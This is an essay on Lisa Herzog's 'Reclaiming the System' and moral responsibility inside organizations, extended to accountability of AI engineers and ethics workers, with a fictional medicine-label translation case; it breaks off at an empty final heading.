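# Lisa Herzog's "Reclaiming the System" and moral responsibility inside organizations

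## The book and its picture of organizations

*Reclaiming the System* (2018), by the German political philosopher Lisa Herzog, is about moral responsibility at work, especially in large organizations, where somebody else sets the task and hundreds of colleagues contribute to the result. Herzog rejects the common picture of people in such organizations as cogs who can't be blamed for what the machine does. She grants that large organizations, public and private, put unusual moral pressure on the people in them, but argues that these organizations can still leave room for responsible action if their structures and the society around them support it.

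### Origin and method

Herzog trained in economics and philosophy in Munich and Oxford. Her *CV and list of publications* (2023) lists a postdoctoral position in Frankfurt from 2013 to 2016, on the project "Moral Agents in Financial Markets", with a year's leave at Stanford. In 2019 she moved to the University of Groningen, where she became dean of philosophy in 2023.

The book grew out of Herzog's years in Frankfurt. In a blog post from that time, *Ethics for "cogs in the wheel"*, she explains that while writing about economic justice and markets, she came to think that many of the ills people blame on markets have at least as much to do with organizations. A bank clerk who sells a customer an unsuitable loan, for example, is acting in a market, but also has a sales target, a supervisor and a rulebook. The book's title alludes to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's warning that "the system",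 meaning the economy and the state bureaucracy, was colonizing the "lifeworld", the part of everyday life where people settle matters by talking to one another. Herzog wants to bring basic moral standards from the lifeworld back into the system.

Philosophers had mostly neglected moral responsibility inside organizations, and Herzog thinks the division of their subject explains why. In *How to face the moral challenges of organizations from the inside*, an essay for the blog of her publisher, Oxford University Press, she says that moral philosophy looks at the choices of individuals, while political philosophy asks what the institutions of a just society would be. Neither fully covers employees, who make their own choices but within roles that other people have designed. Herzog's example is climate change. Someone may sincerely believe that the economy should emit less carbon and still fail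 to act on that belief when booking a holiday. The gap between belief and action is often wider at work, where people have much less choice about what their skills and energy are used for.

The first part, "Moral Responsibility in Challenging Contexts", sets out the book's moral premises and defines organizations. The middle part covers rules, divided knowledge, organizational culture and the employee's relation to her role, where Herzog develops her ideal of "transformational agency". The last part covers legal reform and workplace democracy.

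Herzog first read social psychology and organization theory, but she wanted to understand "from the inside" what working in an organization means, so she began interviewing practitioners. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the most detailed account of the book used here, she interviewed 32 people from large organizations of various kinds. Herzog says many of the interviews became long conversations about moral questions on the job and about power and powerlessness. She combines them with the ideas of three older theorists: Max Weber, whose work on bureaucracy provides her definition of an organization; Émile Durkheim, the classic sociologist of the division of labour; and Hannah Arendt, from whom she takes the idea of a conscience that people hear in solitude, once they have set their roles aside.

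In the blog post, Herzog claims only that she uses the stories from her interviews to "illustrate" the dimensions of organizational life that she analyses. She and the political theorist Bernardo Zacka make a more ambitious case in *Fieldwork in Political Theory* (2017). They argue that an "ethnographic sensibility", close attention to how people in a particular setting understand what they are doing, can help moral argument in five ways. It can show what a situation demands of the people in it, identify the obstacles they meet when they try to respond, help to evaluate a practice against a given set of values, refine our understanding of the values themselves, and expose hidden assumptions about what the social world is made of. They also discuss the dangers: absorption in the perspective of the people studied, bias, and particularism (getting stuck in the single case).

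Interviews provide less evidence than months of observation, since the interviewer hears one side of an event, sometimes years later. They can still show that a kind of moral problem exists and how it looks to someone who has to deal with it before the end of a shift, both of which a theorist who does no fieldwork could easily miss. But 32 interviews cannot show how common a problem is or what causes it, and they cannot establish that someone acted wrongly. A nurse may sincerely call a rota unjust when it was fair to everyone on the ward. Judging the rota requires a moral premise as well as her report, and Herzog needs premises that readers will accept before they have accepted the rest of the book.

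### Three basic moral norms

She proposes three, which she takes to hold throughout society and therefore inside organizations too:

1. Respect all individuals.
2. Avoid harming others through one's own individual action.
3. Avoid contributing to harm that people cause collectively.

Herzog regards respect as "straightforward". It rules out the idea that some people are naturally above others, and it fits the liberal notion of "free and equal citizens". She uses "harm" in its common-sense meaning, which includes both physical harm and psychological harm, such as "a psychologically toxic atmosphere". Collective harm matters most for large organizations because it covers results that no single employee causes.

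The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks that Herzog moves too fast here, because she does not explain why these norms are the basic ones, whether there could be others, or whether they are ranked. The lack of a ranking is a practical problem. An employee who has promised a colleague confidentiality, and then learns from that colleague about a danger to customers, has a reason under one norm to stay silent and a reason under another to speak. The reviewer also thinks that "respect" involves more than Herzog's word "straightforward" suggests. Herzog says that equal respect "translates" into the requirement that genuine ethical discussion take place from a position of equality, which is already a principle that could restrict the arguments people may make in public. Toxic atmospheres are not always easy to gauge.

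These complaints are not equally serious. When a firm hides injuries or defrauds its customers, hardly anyone will ask Herzog to derive the norm against harm, and much of the book can rely on such cases. Her thin justification for the norms matters more when she bases her case for workplace democracy on them, because many people who accept all three norms would not accept workplace democracy.

Herzog admits that the norm on collective harm does not specify "what" individuals should do or "how much". She argues that one can still defend the claim that they should "do their bit", even if it is hard to say what their bit is. The reviewer finds this answer "less than satisfactory".

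People can have a duty even when it is unclear how much it requires. Most people believe they ought to help those in need, though few could say how much they should give. Inside an organization, however, this vagueness creates a particular problem. An accountant in a company of ten thousand can truthfully say that her own contribution to its emissions is tiny, and so can every colleague whose help she would need to change anything. If each of them decides what their own fair share is, they may together do nothing.

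In an essay for Oxford University Press, Herzog imagines a world in which security guards, nurses, accountants, managers and politicians all use their specific skills and local knowledge to reduce emissions. This suggests that a person's share of responsibility depends on what her position lets her see and change. An accountant who notices that the company's reported energy use is wrong has a responsibility regarding that figure that the guard at the gate does not. This helps people work out where their share lies, but not how much of their income or career they must be ready to lose over it, which is usually what an employee in trouble wants to know.

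### Why organizations are morally risky

Even someone who accepts the norms may fail to act on them under pressure, and a body of research seems to show that most people do. The best-known example is Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers to give another person electric shocks of increasing strength (the shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know it), and in the standard version about two thirds continued to the highest level. Some theorists conclude from such findings that the morally responsible individual is largely a fiction, and that situations explain most of the behavior we attribute to character.

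Herzog responds to the challenge in her second chapter, *Moral Responsibility, Socially Embedded* (2018). She accepts that contexts shape behaviour, often more than the people in them suppose, but maintains that people are still responsible. Because the setting affects whether someone acts well, she argues that it is also a moral concern, and that individuals share responsibility for the contexts in which they act. She calls the social support that moral agency needs "scaffolding". Members of an organization therefore share the task of building conditions that make decent conduct easier.

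Milgram's results lend this some support, since they show that people can be influenced for the better as well as for the worse. When two other apparent volunteers refused to go on, only a tenth of the real ones continued to the end. In an organization, a colleague who refuses can likewise make it easier for others to do so.

Even people who bend easily to their surroundings can help reform them, because the pressure on them usually isn't constant. This weakens the objection that the argument is circular because the employees who are supposed to reform their surroundings will bend to them too. A hospital can decide on a quiet afternoon that any nurse may stop an operation when the instrument count is wrong, and a nurse who has to do so at three in the morning then has a rule to support her. The argument does require that somebody has both the calm and the authority to make such arrangements.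 Shared responsibility can hardly mean equal responsibility, since a hospital director can change rules that a cleaner can't.

Organizations need this support more than most settings do. Herzog, following Weber, characterizes an organization as a hierarchy of divided labour structured by rules. The definition covers ministries, car makers, charities and banks. She argues that this structure makes organizations "inherently morally risky". In the reviewer's summary, it exposes employees to hierarchies and separates their actions from consequences that are distant and sometimes unknown.

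Division of labour, hierarchy and distance all contribute to moral problems in organizations. Because labour is divided, an employee handles one step and may never see what the steps add up to. In a hierarchy, the person who carries out a decision is often not the one who made it, so each can look to the other for the justification. The subordinate also depends on the superior for a living. Distance removes a check that works fairly well in private life, where people generally see the hurt they cause. An engineer who approves a cheaper valve will probably never meet the family in whose house it fails. These problems can arise without a wicked purpose or a bad employee, which is why Herzog treats organizations as a "source" of moral problems and not merely the "site" where they occur.

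Calling large organizations "risky" leaves open whether their benefits justify the risk. People usually accept some risk for the sake of a benefit, and large organizations bring considerable benefits, such as producing vaccines on a scale that small workshops cannot match. The reviewer notes that Herzog hardly mentions such trade-offs. At times she seems to want no violations at all, as when she writes that efficiency is valuable "but not at the price of violating basic moral norms". That position is reasonable for grave individual harm, but it is much harder to defend for small contributions to collective harm, which nearly every large organization makes just by heating its buildings. The reviewer adds that, even if Herzog is right about the risks, there may be ways to reduce them other than hers.

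### Rules and exceptions

Herzog begins her discussion of particular dangers with the rulebook, the most visible part of an organization's form. In the book's fifth chapter, *Rules and their Discontents* (2018), she calls rules "double-edged".

Organizational rules help people who each do part of a task work together, because each person needs to know what the others will do. A pharmacist can fill a prescription without questioning the doctor because both follow the same protocol. Rules also protect people from favouritism, since a clerk who must treat all applicants alike cannot put a cousin first. People therefore have moral reasons to follow rules, beyond wanting to keep their jobs, and Herzog thinks these reasons have particular force in organizations.

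Rules can also do harm because they are general. Whoever writes a rule has typical cases in mind and picks a few features to identify them. Herzog calls rules "blunt tools" because social reality is far more fine-grained than any list of features. Eventually a case will have the listed features but lack whatever made them matter. Applying the rule to that case may do someone an injustice or defeat the value the rule was meant to serve.

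Rules can also redirect the attention of the people who follow them, especially when managers tie the rules to incentives, and crowd out the motivation to do the right thing for its own sake. A call-centre worker whose bonus depends on short calls has a reason to stop asking whether the caller's problem is solved. Herzog applies the analysis to corporate codes of ethics too. Since a code is a set of rules, it would probably work badly in unusual cases and encourage box-ticking where an employer rewards compliance.

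Herzog borrows Weber's image of the "iron cage" for organizational rules and says that people can live with them if they stay alert to both their benefits and their dangers. She does not want employees to ignore rules they dislike. In the essay for Oxford University Press, she recommends encouraging employees to use their own judgement and to discuss critical cases with colleagues. The book adds formal procedures she calls "safety vaults" for challenging a rule when applying it would lead to a morally wrong decision.

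In an invented example, a city housing office keeps a waiting list for subsidized flats. Once a year it writes to everyone on the list, and anyone who does not reply within 14 days loses their place. The rule is meant to remove people who have moved away, so that flats do not stand empty while the office tries to reach them. One applicant, who has waited six years, spends the 14 days in intensive care. The office takes a missing reply as a sign that someone no longer needs a flat, but she still needs one. A clerk who follows the rule deletes her name. With a safety vault in place, the clerk can hold the deletion and pass the file to someone with the power to restore her place. That person considers what the deadline is for, sees that deleting her would not serve that purpose, and restores her place.

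The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews grants that the proposal may be plausible, but points out that it needs further procedures to determine which employees will hear such cases and by what criteria. In the housing office, the clerk's supervisor could decide quickly, but her own superiors may judge her by the number of files closed. A separate panel would be more independent but slower. The clerk's colleagues know the work best but may be reluctant to overrule a friend.

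The criteria for exceptions are harder still. If they are detailed, they become another set of rules with atypical cases of their own, but if they are left open, exceptions will tend to go to applicants who are articulate or have a relative with legal training. Exceptions also affect third parties, because everyone behind a restored applicant stays one place further back than the rule would have put them. Two questions would settle the easy cases: whether applying the rule would defeat its purpose, and whether the office would do the same for anyone in the same position. A written record of each exception would help with the rest. If a dozen hospital patients need exceptions in one year, the office should change the rule.

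Herzog gives different advice later in the book. In the chapter on culture, she recommends "a strict orientation towards moral rules" as the best protection against unintended shifts in what an organization's members regard as normal. Where following a norm would be unwise, she suggests working "around" it instead of openly violating it. The reviewer observes that she does not mention the safety vaults here and leaves unclear what working around a norm would mean, practically or morally. Perhaps Herzog has a different sort of rule in mind. An office can amend a filing deadline, whereas someone who openly breaks a norm of honesty may lead those who see it to treat honesty as optional. Even so, the two pieces of advice conflict in practice. The housing clerk could work around the deadline by entering a reply that never came. The applicant would keep her place, but the office would have a false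 record and no reason to change the rule, and the next patient's chances would depend on which clerk opened the file.

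## An employee whose warning was not believed, and what people inside can do

Herzog interviewed a man she calls Henry, whose boss wanted to know whether a new production process was technically feasible. Time was short, so Henry offered to do the analysis overnight. The next morning he reported that the process would not work, and his boss did not believe him. As Herzog tells it, the boss had no good reason to doubt him. He wanted the process to work, and he suspected Henry of exaggerating the problems to avoid a new project. Henry felt so insulted that he still remembered the conversation years later.

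Herzog tells the story in her blog post on "cogs in the wheel" but doesn't say whether the firm went ahead, so the case can't show that Henry's analysis was correct. Readers also hear only his side. The case does show how an organization can lose knowledge even when somebody has stayed up all night to produce it.

### Lost knowledge

Herzog starts from the division of labour. She writes that employees know only "a tiny fraction of the chains of production" they work in. Henry knew the technical details, his boss presumably knew the orders and deadlines, and other people in the firm could have added more information. None of them could make a good decision alone. People with so little information can also become complicit in things they would reject if they knew the whole story. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts the point about complicity but doubts Herzog's claim that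 such ignorance deprives work of meaning. The reviewer thinks people can find their work meaningful without knowing exactly what it contributes to, as long as they know it doesn't serve evil aims.

Divided knowledge would do less harm if people reliably passed on what they knew, but they often have reasons not to. Some of Herzog's interviewees had wondered whether to reveal information that might hurt them. Others asked whether they had to make an extra effort when a colleague was careless with information that mattered, for example, to a hospital patient's treatment. Such conflicts of interest encourage secrecy. In a hierarchy, "the boss only gets the good news" because subordinates also tend to hold back what their superiors won't like.

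Henry delivered the bad news, and his boss rejected it. The rejection may do more damage in the long run than one bad decision about a production process. A colleague who saw the boss dismiss Henry's night of work will probably soften her own next report, and the boss will have no way of knowing that she did.

### Why disbelief can be an injustice

Herzog connects the case with what the philosopher Miranda Fricker named "epistemic injustice", which is wronging people in their capacity as knowers. In Fricker's central case, a hearer gives a speaker too little credence because of prejudice, for example about her gender or race. Herzog finds this kind of discrimination in organizations too, but argues that their structure creates further inequalities, in which some people have the power to refuse to listen or believe and others have to keep silent. She regards this as a moral matter because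 refusing to take people seriously as sources of knowledge also denies them the respect they are owed as persons, and respect is the first of her basic norms.

Henry's case fits Fricker's model only loosely. Nothing in the story suggests that his boss was prejudiced about his gender or race. The boss may have believed that subordinates generally exaggerate difficulties to get out of work, which one could call a prejudice about people of a certain rank. Herzog's broader notion covers the case more easily, but it needs a limit, since employees do sometimes exaggerate, and a manager who receives two conflicting reports has to disbelieve one. Herzog admits that treating people's statements unequally can be justified. The Notre Dame reviewer wishes she had explored this "crucial matter" further.

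One reasonable test is whether the doubter tried to find out if the warning was right. The boss could have asked Henry to explain the calculations, or had a second engineer check them. If the boss had still disagreed after that, Henry might have been disappointed but would have had little reason to feel insulted. In Herzog's account, the boss relied on a suspicion about Henry's motives to settle a technical question he could have checked.

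Herzog places the duty to prevent such gaps mostly on people in positions of power, who must make sure that everyone can speak up and that someone listens. One reason to agree with her is that a subordinate with unwelcome news may risk a promotion or a job, while the superior who listens usually loses only an hour. Another is that superiors decide who attends meetings and what happens to reports.

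A 2021 Dutch report by Bokhorst and Overman, which reconstructs how 38 public and semi-public organizations declined, gives this some empirical support. Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek point out in *How Institutions Decay* that in almost every case the processes for control and voice were missing, worked badly or had been pushed aside, and that this was more likely the longer the top director had been in office. At the housing corporation Rochdale, the director stayed for 19 years and had the organization pay for a 160,000-euro Maserati. A whistleblower had reported irregularities long before the press took an interest, but the external regulator did not intervene. Because the report studied organizations that had already gone wrong, it doesn't show how many healthy ones have equally weak controls. Rochdale does show that an employee's warning achieves little if the people with the power to act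 ignore it.

### Trust and reciprocity

Herzog thinks formal controls are not enough, because people can get around them. Her interviewees described falsified accounts and manipulated IT systems. She thinks organizations also need a good "epistemic culture", meaning habits of sharing, hearing and believing information. In her view, such a culture depends heavily on reciprocity, since people who receive fair treatment and relevant information tend to share what they know in return. Disrespect leads to distrust, which can set off a self-reinforcing decline.

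Herzog and colleagues describe such a decline at a marketing company, which Cha and Edmondson studied in 2006. The chief executive had promised openness, equality and a sense of "family", and at first the employees excused his occasional lapses, such as failing to share information about a hiring decision. Then he decided to expand the company. In three years it grew from 12 employees and 300 projects to more than 30 employees and 770 projects a year, and the staff took this as evidence of greed. Eight more incidents followed over the next four years. By then employees had stopped asking him to explain himself, so each one confirmed what they already thought.

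The subordinates in this company made the same mistake as Henry's boss when they assumed a bad motive without checking it. So reciprocity places demands on people at the bottom too, although a chief executive has far more opportunities to repair the damage.

Herzog also writes that trust is "notoriously difficult to establish in social relations that are hierarchical". The Notre Dame reviewer objects that it can grow in hierarchical groups, such as military and surgical teams, and between children and parents. That is true, but Herzog claimed only that it is difficult, not that it is impossible. Trusting a superior's skill is also different from trusting him to listen to an unwelcome report, and Herzog's argument depends on the second. A theatre nurse may have complete confidence in a surgeon's skill and still hesitate to tell him that a swab is missing. Some hospitals deliberately try to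 build this second kind of trust. Under the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, everyone in the room gives their name and role before the first incision, partly so that junior staff will find it easier to speak later.

Surgical teams also have advantages that Henry's firm probably lacked. Everyone is in the same room, they all want the patient to survive, and they soon find out whether the operation went well. In a large company, the person who reports a problem and the person who decides what to do about it may want different things, and neither may ever see the result. The objection therefore limits Herzog's argument without defeating it. Hierarchy seems to damage trust mainly when people also have different interests and are far from the consequences. A firm might then improve matters a good deal by having people work together toward a result they can all see, while keeping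 its chain of command. This weakens any argument that organizations should be flatter simply because they need trust.

### Cultural drift

An organization's wider culture can also get worse without anyone deciding it should. Herzog (2020) calls this a "cultural slope" and explains when it can occur in *Lying, Misleading, and the Argument from Cultural Slopes*. People adapt their behaviour to what they take to be the prevailing norms, and written codes can't hold those norms in place. They also see much more of their colleagues' behaviour than they have time to discuss, so they have to guess at the reasons for it. If someone visibly departs from a norm, others may conclude that this is now acceptable and do the same. The next departure then starts from a lower baseline.

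Herzog compares this with Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers. Once experts had accepted several of them, further forgeries were easier to pass off, because the "Vermeers" used for comparison now included van Meegeren's own work. Who painted a picture is a fact regardless of what experts believe, but a company's norm of honesty consists only of what its members do and how they react to one another, so nothing outside their behaviour can show them that the norm has slipped.

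The psychological evidence for the first step is good. In Solomon Asch's experiments of 1951, participants compared the lengths of lines after several of the experimenter's confederates had confidently given the wrong answer, and three quarters of the participants went along with the majority at least once. Social influence can also encourage good conduct. Senior Indonesian civil servants who read about hypothetical cases were much less inclined to take a bribe if peers or superiors had already refused one. But these studies measured individual responses in set situations. Evidence that whole organizations drift over the years comes mostly from case histories, above all the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Vaughan found a "normalization of deviance" at NASA, whose idea of an acceptable risk had shifted little by little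 until managers approved a launch despite well-known dangers.

Herzog's remedy is to follow moral rules strictly, and her 2020 paper helps explain why. A simple rule such as "do not lie" gives everyone the same fixed standard, and breaches are fairly easy to recognize. "Do not mislead" is harder to enforce because it depends on what the speaker intended and whether the listener should have asked another question.

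An example in the paper may also show what Herzog means by working "around" a norm, advice that is hard to reconcile with her formal procedures for exceptions. A team leader has already picked someone for a post that is officially still open, and an employee asks about it on behalf of a friend. Answering "Sure, I haven't decided yet" would be a lie, while "Oh, I'm sure we'll find a good person" would only be misleading. Herzog assumes for the sake of argument that some deception is justified here, and argues that the misleading answer can be the lesser evil because it is less likely to erode the team's norm against lying.

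If working around a norm involves this, it has serious drawbacks. The friend may still waste a weekend on an application. And if the employee finds out, he will start to examine everything his team leader says for what it leaves out, which would damage the team's epistemic culture even though the team had kept its rule against lying.

Herzog's own account of cultural slopes suggests a better solution. Slopes start where people can see an act but not the reasons for it. When someone requests an exception openly and a responsible person grants it with reasons, colleagues have much less to misread. Formal exceptions are therefore easier to combine with strict norms than quiet evasion is, though they are not completely safe. NASA's engineers and managers discussed the damage to the shuttle's seals in formal reviews and accepted it flight after flight. Whoever grants exceptions has to compare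 each one with the original standard, because a new exception will nearly always look small next to the previous one.

### Transformational agency

Somebody has to notice that the standard is slipping, and this requires some distance from the job. Herzog looks for a middle way between identifying completely with an organization and separating oneself from it radically. An insurance adjuster who identifies completely with her job has no standpoint from which to question how her department treats claims. A colleague who sees the job as a role he plays until five o'clock keeps his private values, but they make no difference to the claimants. In her essay for Oxford University Press, Herzog adds that pretending to be someone else for eight hours a day is exhausting and may be psychologically harmful.

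She describes two kinds of reflection that can keep an employee between these extremes. The first is Arendt's solitary conscience, from which a person learns only what not to do. Through it, the adjuster may realize that she cannot sign another refusal she believes is wrong, but she won't learn how to change the department. For that she needs the second kind, which is looking at the situation from the perspectives of her other roles or of other people. As the daughter of an elderly claimant, she might see that the form is incomprehensible, and by thinking as a lawyer would, she might see which sentence to rewrite.

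Both forms of reflection can fail. Years in the same office may have dulled the adjuster's conscience, and imagining a claimant's view is less reliable than asking a claimant. Herzog also says employees should not be so "pressed" that they have hardly any time to reflect.

The political scientist Maxwell Cameron and Herzog reviewed each other's books in the journal *Perspectives on Politics* in 2019. Cameron's book, *Political Institutions and Practical Wisdom*, argues that good institutions depend on wise practitioners, according to UBC Political Science's page on it. Cameron's (2019) *Response to Lisa Herzog’s review of Political Institutions and Practical Wisdom* warns that single-mindedly pursuing any goal, such as a high score on a supposedly objective measure, can disadvantage people who must balance several goals. He thinks political scientists should apply Herzog's insights to parties,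 legislatures and constitutional design. His warning also applies to the insurance office, where an adjuster who stops to consider the claimant's perspective will come last if the department ranks adjusters by the number of files they close.

Herzog calls the person who puts such reflection into practice a "transformational agent". According to the publisher's description, this agent approaches her job in a "critical, creative way" without giving up basic moral norms. She normally prefers "voice" to "exit", the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 terms for objecting and leaving. An employee who leaves protects her integrity, but she takes her knowledge of the problem with her, and her successor may be less troubled by it.

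The preference for voice has limits. An employee may have to leave if the organization insists that she take part in something against her conscience. Herzog evidently accepts this, since she wants social insurance for people who leave for moral reasons. Voice can also be useless, as it was for the whistleblower at Rochdale. The risk an employee takes by speaking up depends largely on her legal protection against dismissal.

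Herzog is also not entirely clear about what employees should use their voice for. She denies that she wants to politicize the workplace, because "what is at stake is compliance with basic moral norms". Near the end of the book, however, she attacks the idea that people may not raise "moral or political concerns" at work. The narrower version, limited to basic moral norms, is much easier to defend. Most managers would accept an employee objecting to a dangerous product, but many would not accept a debate about tax policy in the same meeting.

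Herzog hopes that an exchange of reasons gives the better argument a chance against "the more visible signal sent by the more powerful player". The Notre Dame reviewer is less hopeful, because discussions have their own power relations, people may dismiss a view as ideological or out of date, and those who lose the argument may feel humiliated. The reviewer suggests that some employees would prefer a hierarchical workplace with decent everyday morals. That may well be true, but such a workplace also needs somebody to speak up when its morals begin to decline.

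### What Henry, his boss and the firm owe

Herzog's blog post does not say what duties everyone in Henry's case had, but her account implies some. Henry had a duty to give his boss an honest report that another engineer could check, and he seems to have at least been honest. After his boss rejected the report, his duties depended on the stakes. If the process would only have wasted money, he could reasonably have put his findings in writing and done no more. If it might have injured the workers who ran it, the norms against harm would have required him to try again, and to go to somebody else if his boss still refused to listen. He also had some duty not to retaliate by keeping quiet the next time, although his boss had made that harder.

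The boss owed more because he had asked the question, had the power to ignore the answer, and knew, or should have known, that he was hoping for a yes. His position gave him particular reason to distrust his own doubts. He should have examined the analysis before he questioned Henry's motives, and once he realized he had dismissed it unfairly, he owed Henry an apology. An apology might also have persuaded Henry's colleagues that bad news was still welcome.

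The firm is partly responsible because it arranged the work in a way that made the suspicion plausible. The employee who judged whether a project was feasible also had to do the extra work if it was, and a manager who wanted the project decided whether to accept his report. The firm could have given the follow-up work to someone else, or sent disputed findings to an engineer with no stake in the outcome. It could also have allowed more than one night for the analysis.

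## AI engineers and responsibility for the harm their products do

Most AI products pass through several teams, and often several companies, before anyone uses them. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about how this affects their sense of responsibility. Employers increasingly expect AI engineers to follow "responsible AI" guidelines and fill in checklists about the harm their systems might do. The engineers readily admitted that harm could occur, but many did not think it was their job to address it. They assumed that someone else would, almost always someone outside their own team.

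Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to the way software is built. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing what is inside. A camera system that detects intruders at a power plant may begin as university research, become a free module in an open-source library, and then go to a contractor who trains it on the plant's equipment. Working this way saves a lot of effort. But the engineers had extended the principle from code to people, and did not consider themselves responsible for what happened outside their module.

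The engineers tended to place responsibility elsewhere, whatever their position in the supply chain. One compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making equipment and can't stop a buyer from turning the pipe into gun barrels. Another, who had assembled a translation demo from existing components, said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Even a technical lead who worked much closer to the users, at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients, was relieved that program managers dealt with those clients for him.

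### What the excuses are worth

This is the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to an outcome and it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in government, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), a paper from Maastricht University, uses their work to examine how AI developers account for themselves. It argues that the industry unjustifiably treats developers as central to the business but marginal as moral agents. The paper also draws on Alasdair MacIntyre's account of moral agency in the professions. It finds in earlier studies that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role. But they lack a community that would examine their choices, and often a workplace that lets them act on their conclusions.

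This fits Herzog's view that moral agency needs social support. Some of Widder and Nafus's interviews also illustrate her advice to look at one's job from the standpoint of one's other roles. One engineer worked on a general-purpose AI framework, which at the office seemed to have no specific application. When acquaintances asked whether his work helped drones kill people, he found he couldn't simply deny it.

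Tricia Griffin interviewed more than 40 developers for a doctorate at Maastricht University. In the university's *AI's moral architects*, she leaves legal responsibility with the companies that deploy a system, or their chief executives, but says developers should have to account for their own choices. Being one of three hundred contributors may greatly reduce an engineer's share of the blame, but it doesn't excuse her from explaining why she chose one set of training data over another.

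The excuse that an engineer has no control is partly true. Someone whose free code library has 10,000 users can't follow what each of them does with it. But control comes in degrees. One of the teams in Widder and Nafus's study removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection (whether a picture contains a face) into face recognition (whose face it is). A determined user could still do it, but with more work.

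Another participant used her influence less openly. A client wanted her team to track the movements of garment workers on video. She watched the recordings, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realized that the software would report them whenever they rested. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. The workers escaped that system, but nobody had told the client or her employer what was wrong with it. Herzog's transformational agent would have taken the riskier course of trying to get the company to decide whether it took such jobs, so that the next team would not have to stall as well.

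### Employees whose job is to raise problems

Some companies employ specialists to ask the questions that engineers leave aside. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly to them, but conflict arose when their advice threatened a launch date, because managers judged teams by launches and by measures such as revenue or monthly users. Frequent reorganizations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on to get things done.

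Since the specialists rarely had authority to stop a product, they had to rely on persuasion and bore the risk personally. A man whom Ali and colleagues call Dave had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle, with no protection. Several interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalized groups, who often felt most obliged to speak up. Many others declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the sample may miss some of the worst experiences.

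Both studies are several years old, and the profession has changed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Early studies often found engineers who had never thought about fairness, or who tested for it only after a scandal. Since 2023, researchers have found many more companies with specialist posts, established tests and internal reviews. Yet more than 120 of the papers report that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys, largely with people in the United States. It is better evidence of what practitioners experience than of whether the new procedures prevent harm.

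Specialist posts can also reproduce the original problem, because engineers can pass questions about harm to the responsible-AI team. Widder and Nafus found teams that gave their ethics paperwork to contractors, who knew less about the system than the people who had built it. In a literature review, *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), Ruster identifies four common barriers: modular thinking, organizational culture, people's lack of power to act and the belief that technology is neutral. A software toolkit for detecting bias does little to address any of these.

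### A worked example: the medicine label

The following case is fictional, and the conclusions about it are not Herzog's, though they rest on her three norms.

Noor works for a company that publishes a model for translating English into Spanish. She has noticed that when a text is only a few words long, the model sometimes copies a word instead of translating it. This hardly affects its average score, so she doesn't mention it in the documentation. Tomas, at a software firm, shrinks the model until it runs on a cheap label printer. The smaller model copies words more often, but he tests it on the same long news articles that Noor used, and the score barely drops. Ellen's company sells the printer to pharmacies and advertises that they no longer need a Spanish speaker to check their labels. One label should tell a patient to take a tablet once a day. The printer leaves "once" in English, and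 in Spanish *once* means eleven. The patient takes eleven tablets and ends up in hospital.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why such risks go unnoticed, all of which apply here. Companies keep what they know to themselves, suppliers may not realize that they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when people combine several components. The paper proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", which makes Herzog's demand that people "do their bit" somewhat more specific.

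The norm against contributing to collective harm is the main one that applies to Noor. She could not have known about the pharmacies, but she did know about the copying, and people later in the process could not easily have guessed it. Her responsibility was to write two sentences in the documentation and give users an address for reporting errors. She did not have to imagine every possible use of the model.

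One objection to even this modest demand is that Noor may know of eighty small flaws, and only hindsight makes this one stand out. If she lists all eighty, Tomas will probably stop reading. But she could reasonably start with the errors that users are least likely to notice, and a copied word that means something else in Spanish belongs near the top of that list.

Tomas knew that the labels would carry doses. He prepared a device for giving medical instructions and never tested it on such instructions, so the norm against individual harm applies to him directly. A Spanish-speaking pharmacist could have read a few hundred sample labels in a day. If his manager refused him that day, Tomas should have stated in writing that nobody had tested the printer on labels, and declined to approve it. The manager would then bear more of the responsibility, since he set the deadline and chose the score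 for judging the work.

Ellen may understand nothing about translation models, but she knew that many of her customers could not read the labels they were handing out. She promised them a level of safety she had no evidence for. The norm of respect also applies to her. Pharmacists would still read English labels before giving them to patients, but Spanish speakers would lose that check. Ellen should have asked Tomas's firm how it had tested the printer, and dropped the safety claim until she had a satisfactory answer.

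All three also have duties after the accident. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish the four responses in their title and point out that failures in AI supply chains are hard to isolate and correct. Ellen's company can recall the printers and compensate the patient, but only Tomas can repair the smaller model. Other firms may also have built products on Noor's original model, and they will go on using it unless she hears about the accident.

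Herzog's framework needs an addition here because it relies on superiors who listen, and Noor, Tomas and Ellen have no common superior and may never have exchanged a message. Contracts would have to serve some of the functions that a good manager serves inside one organization. Widder and Nafus suggest contractual obligations between suppliers and customers, and documentation that each company updates with what it has learned before passing a model on. For instance, Tomas's firm could require Ellen's company by contract to forward every complaint about a label within a day.

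### When software takes over decisions

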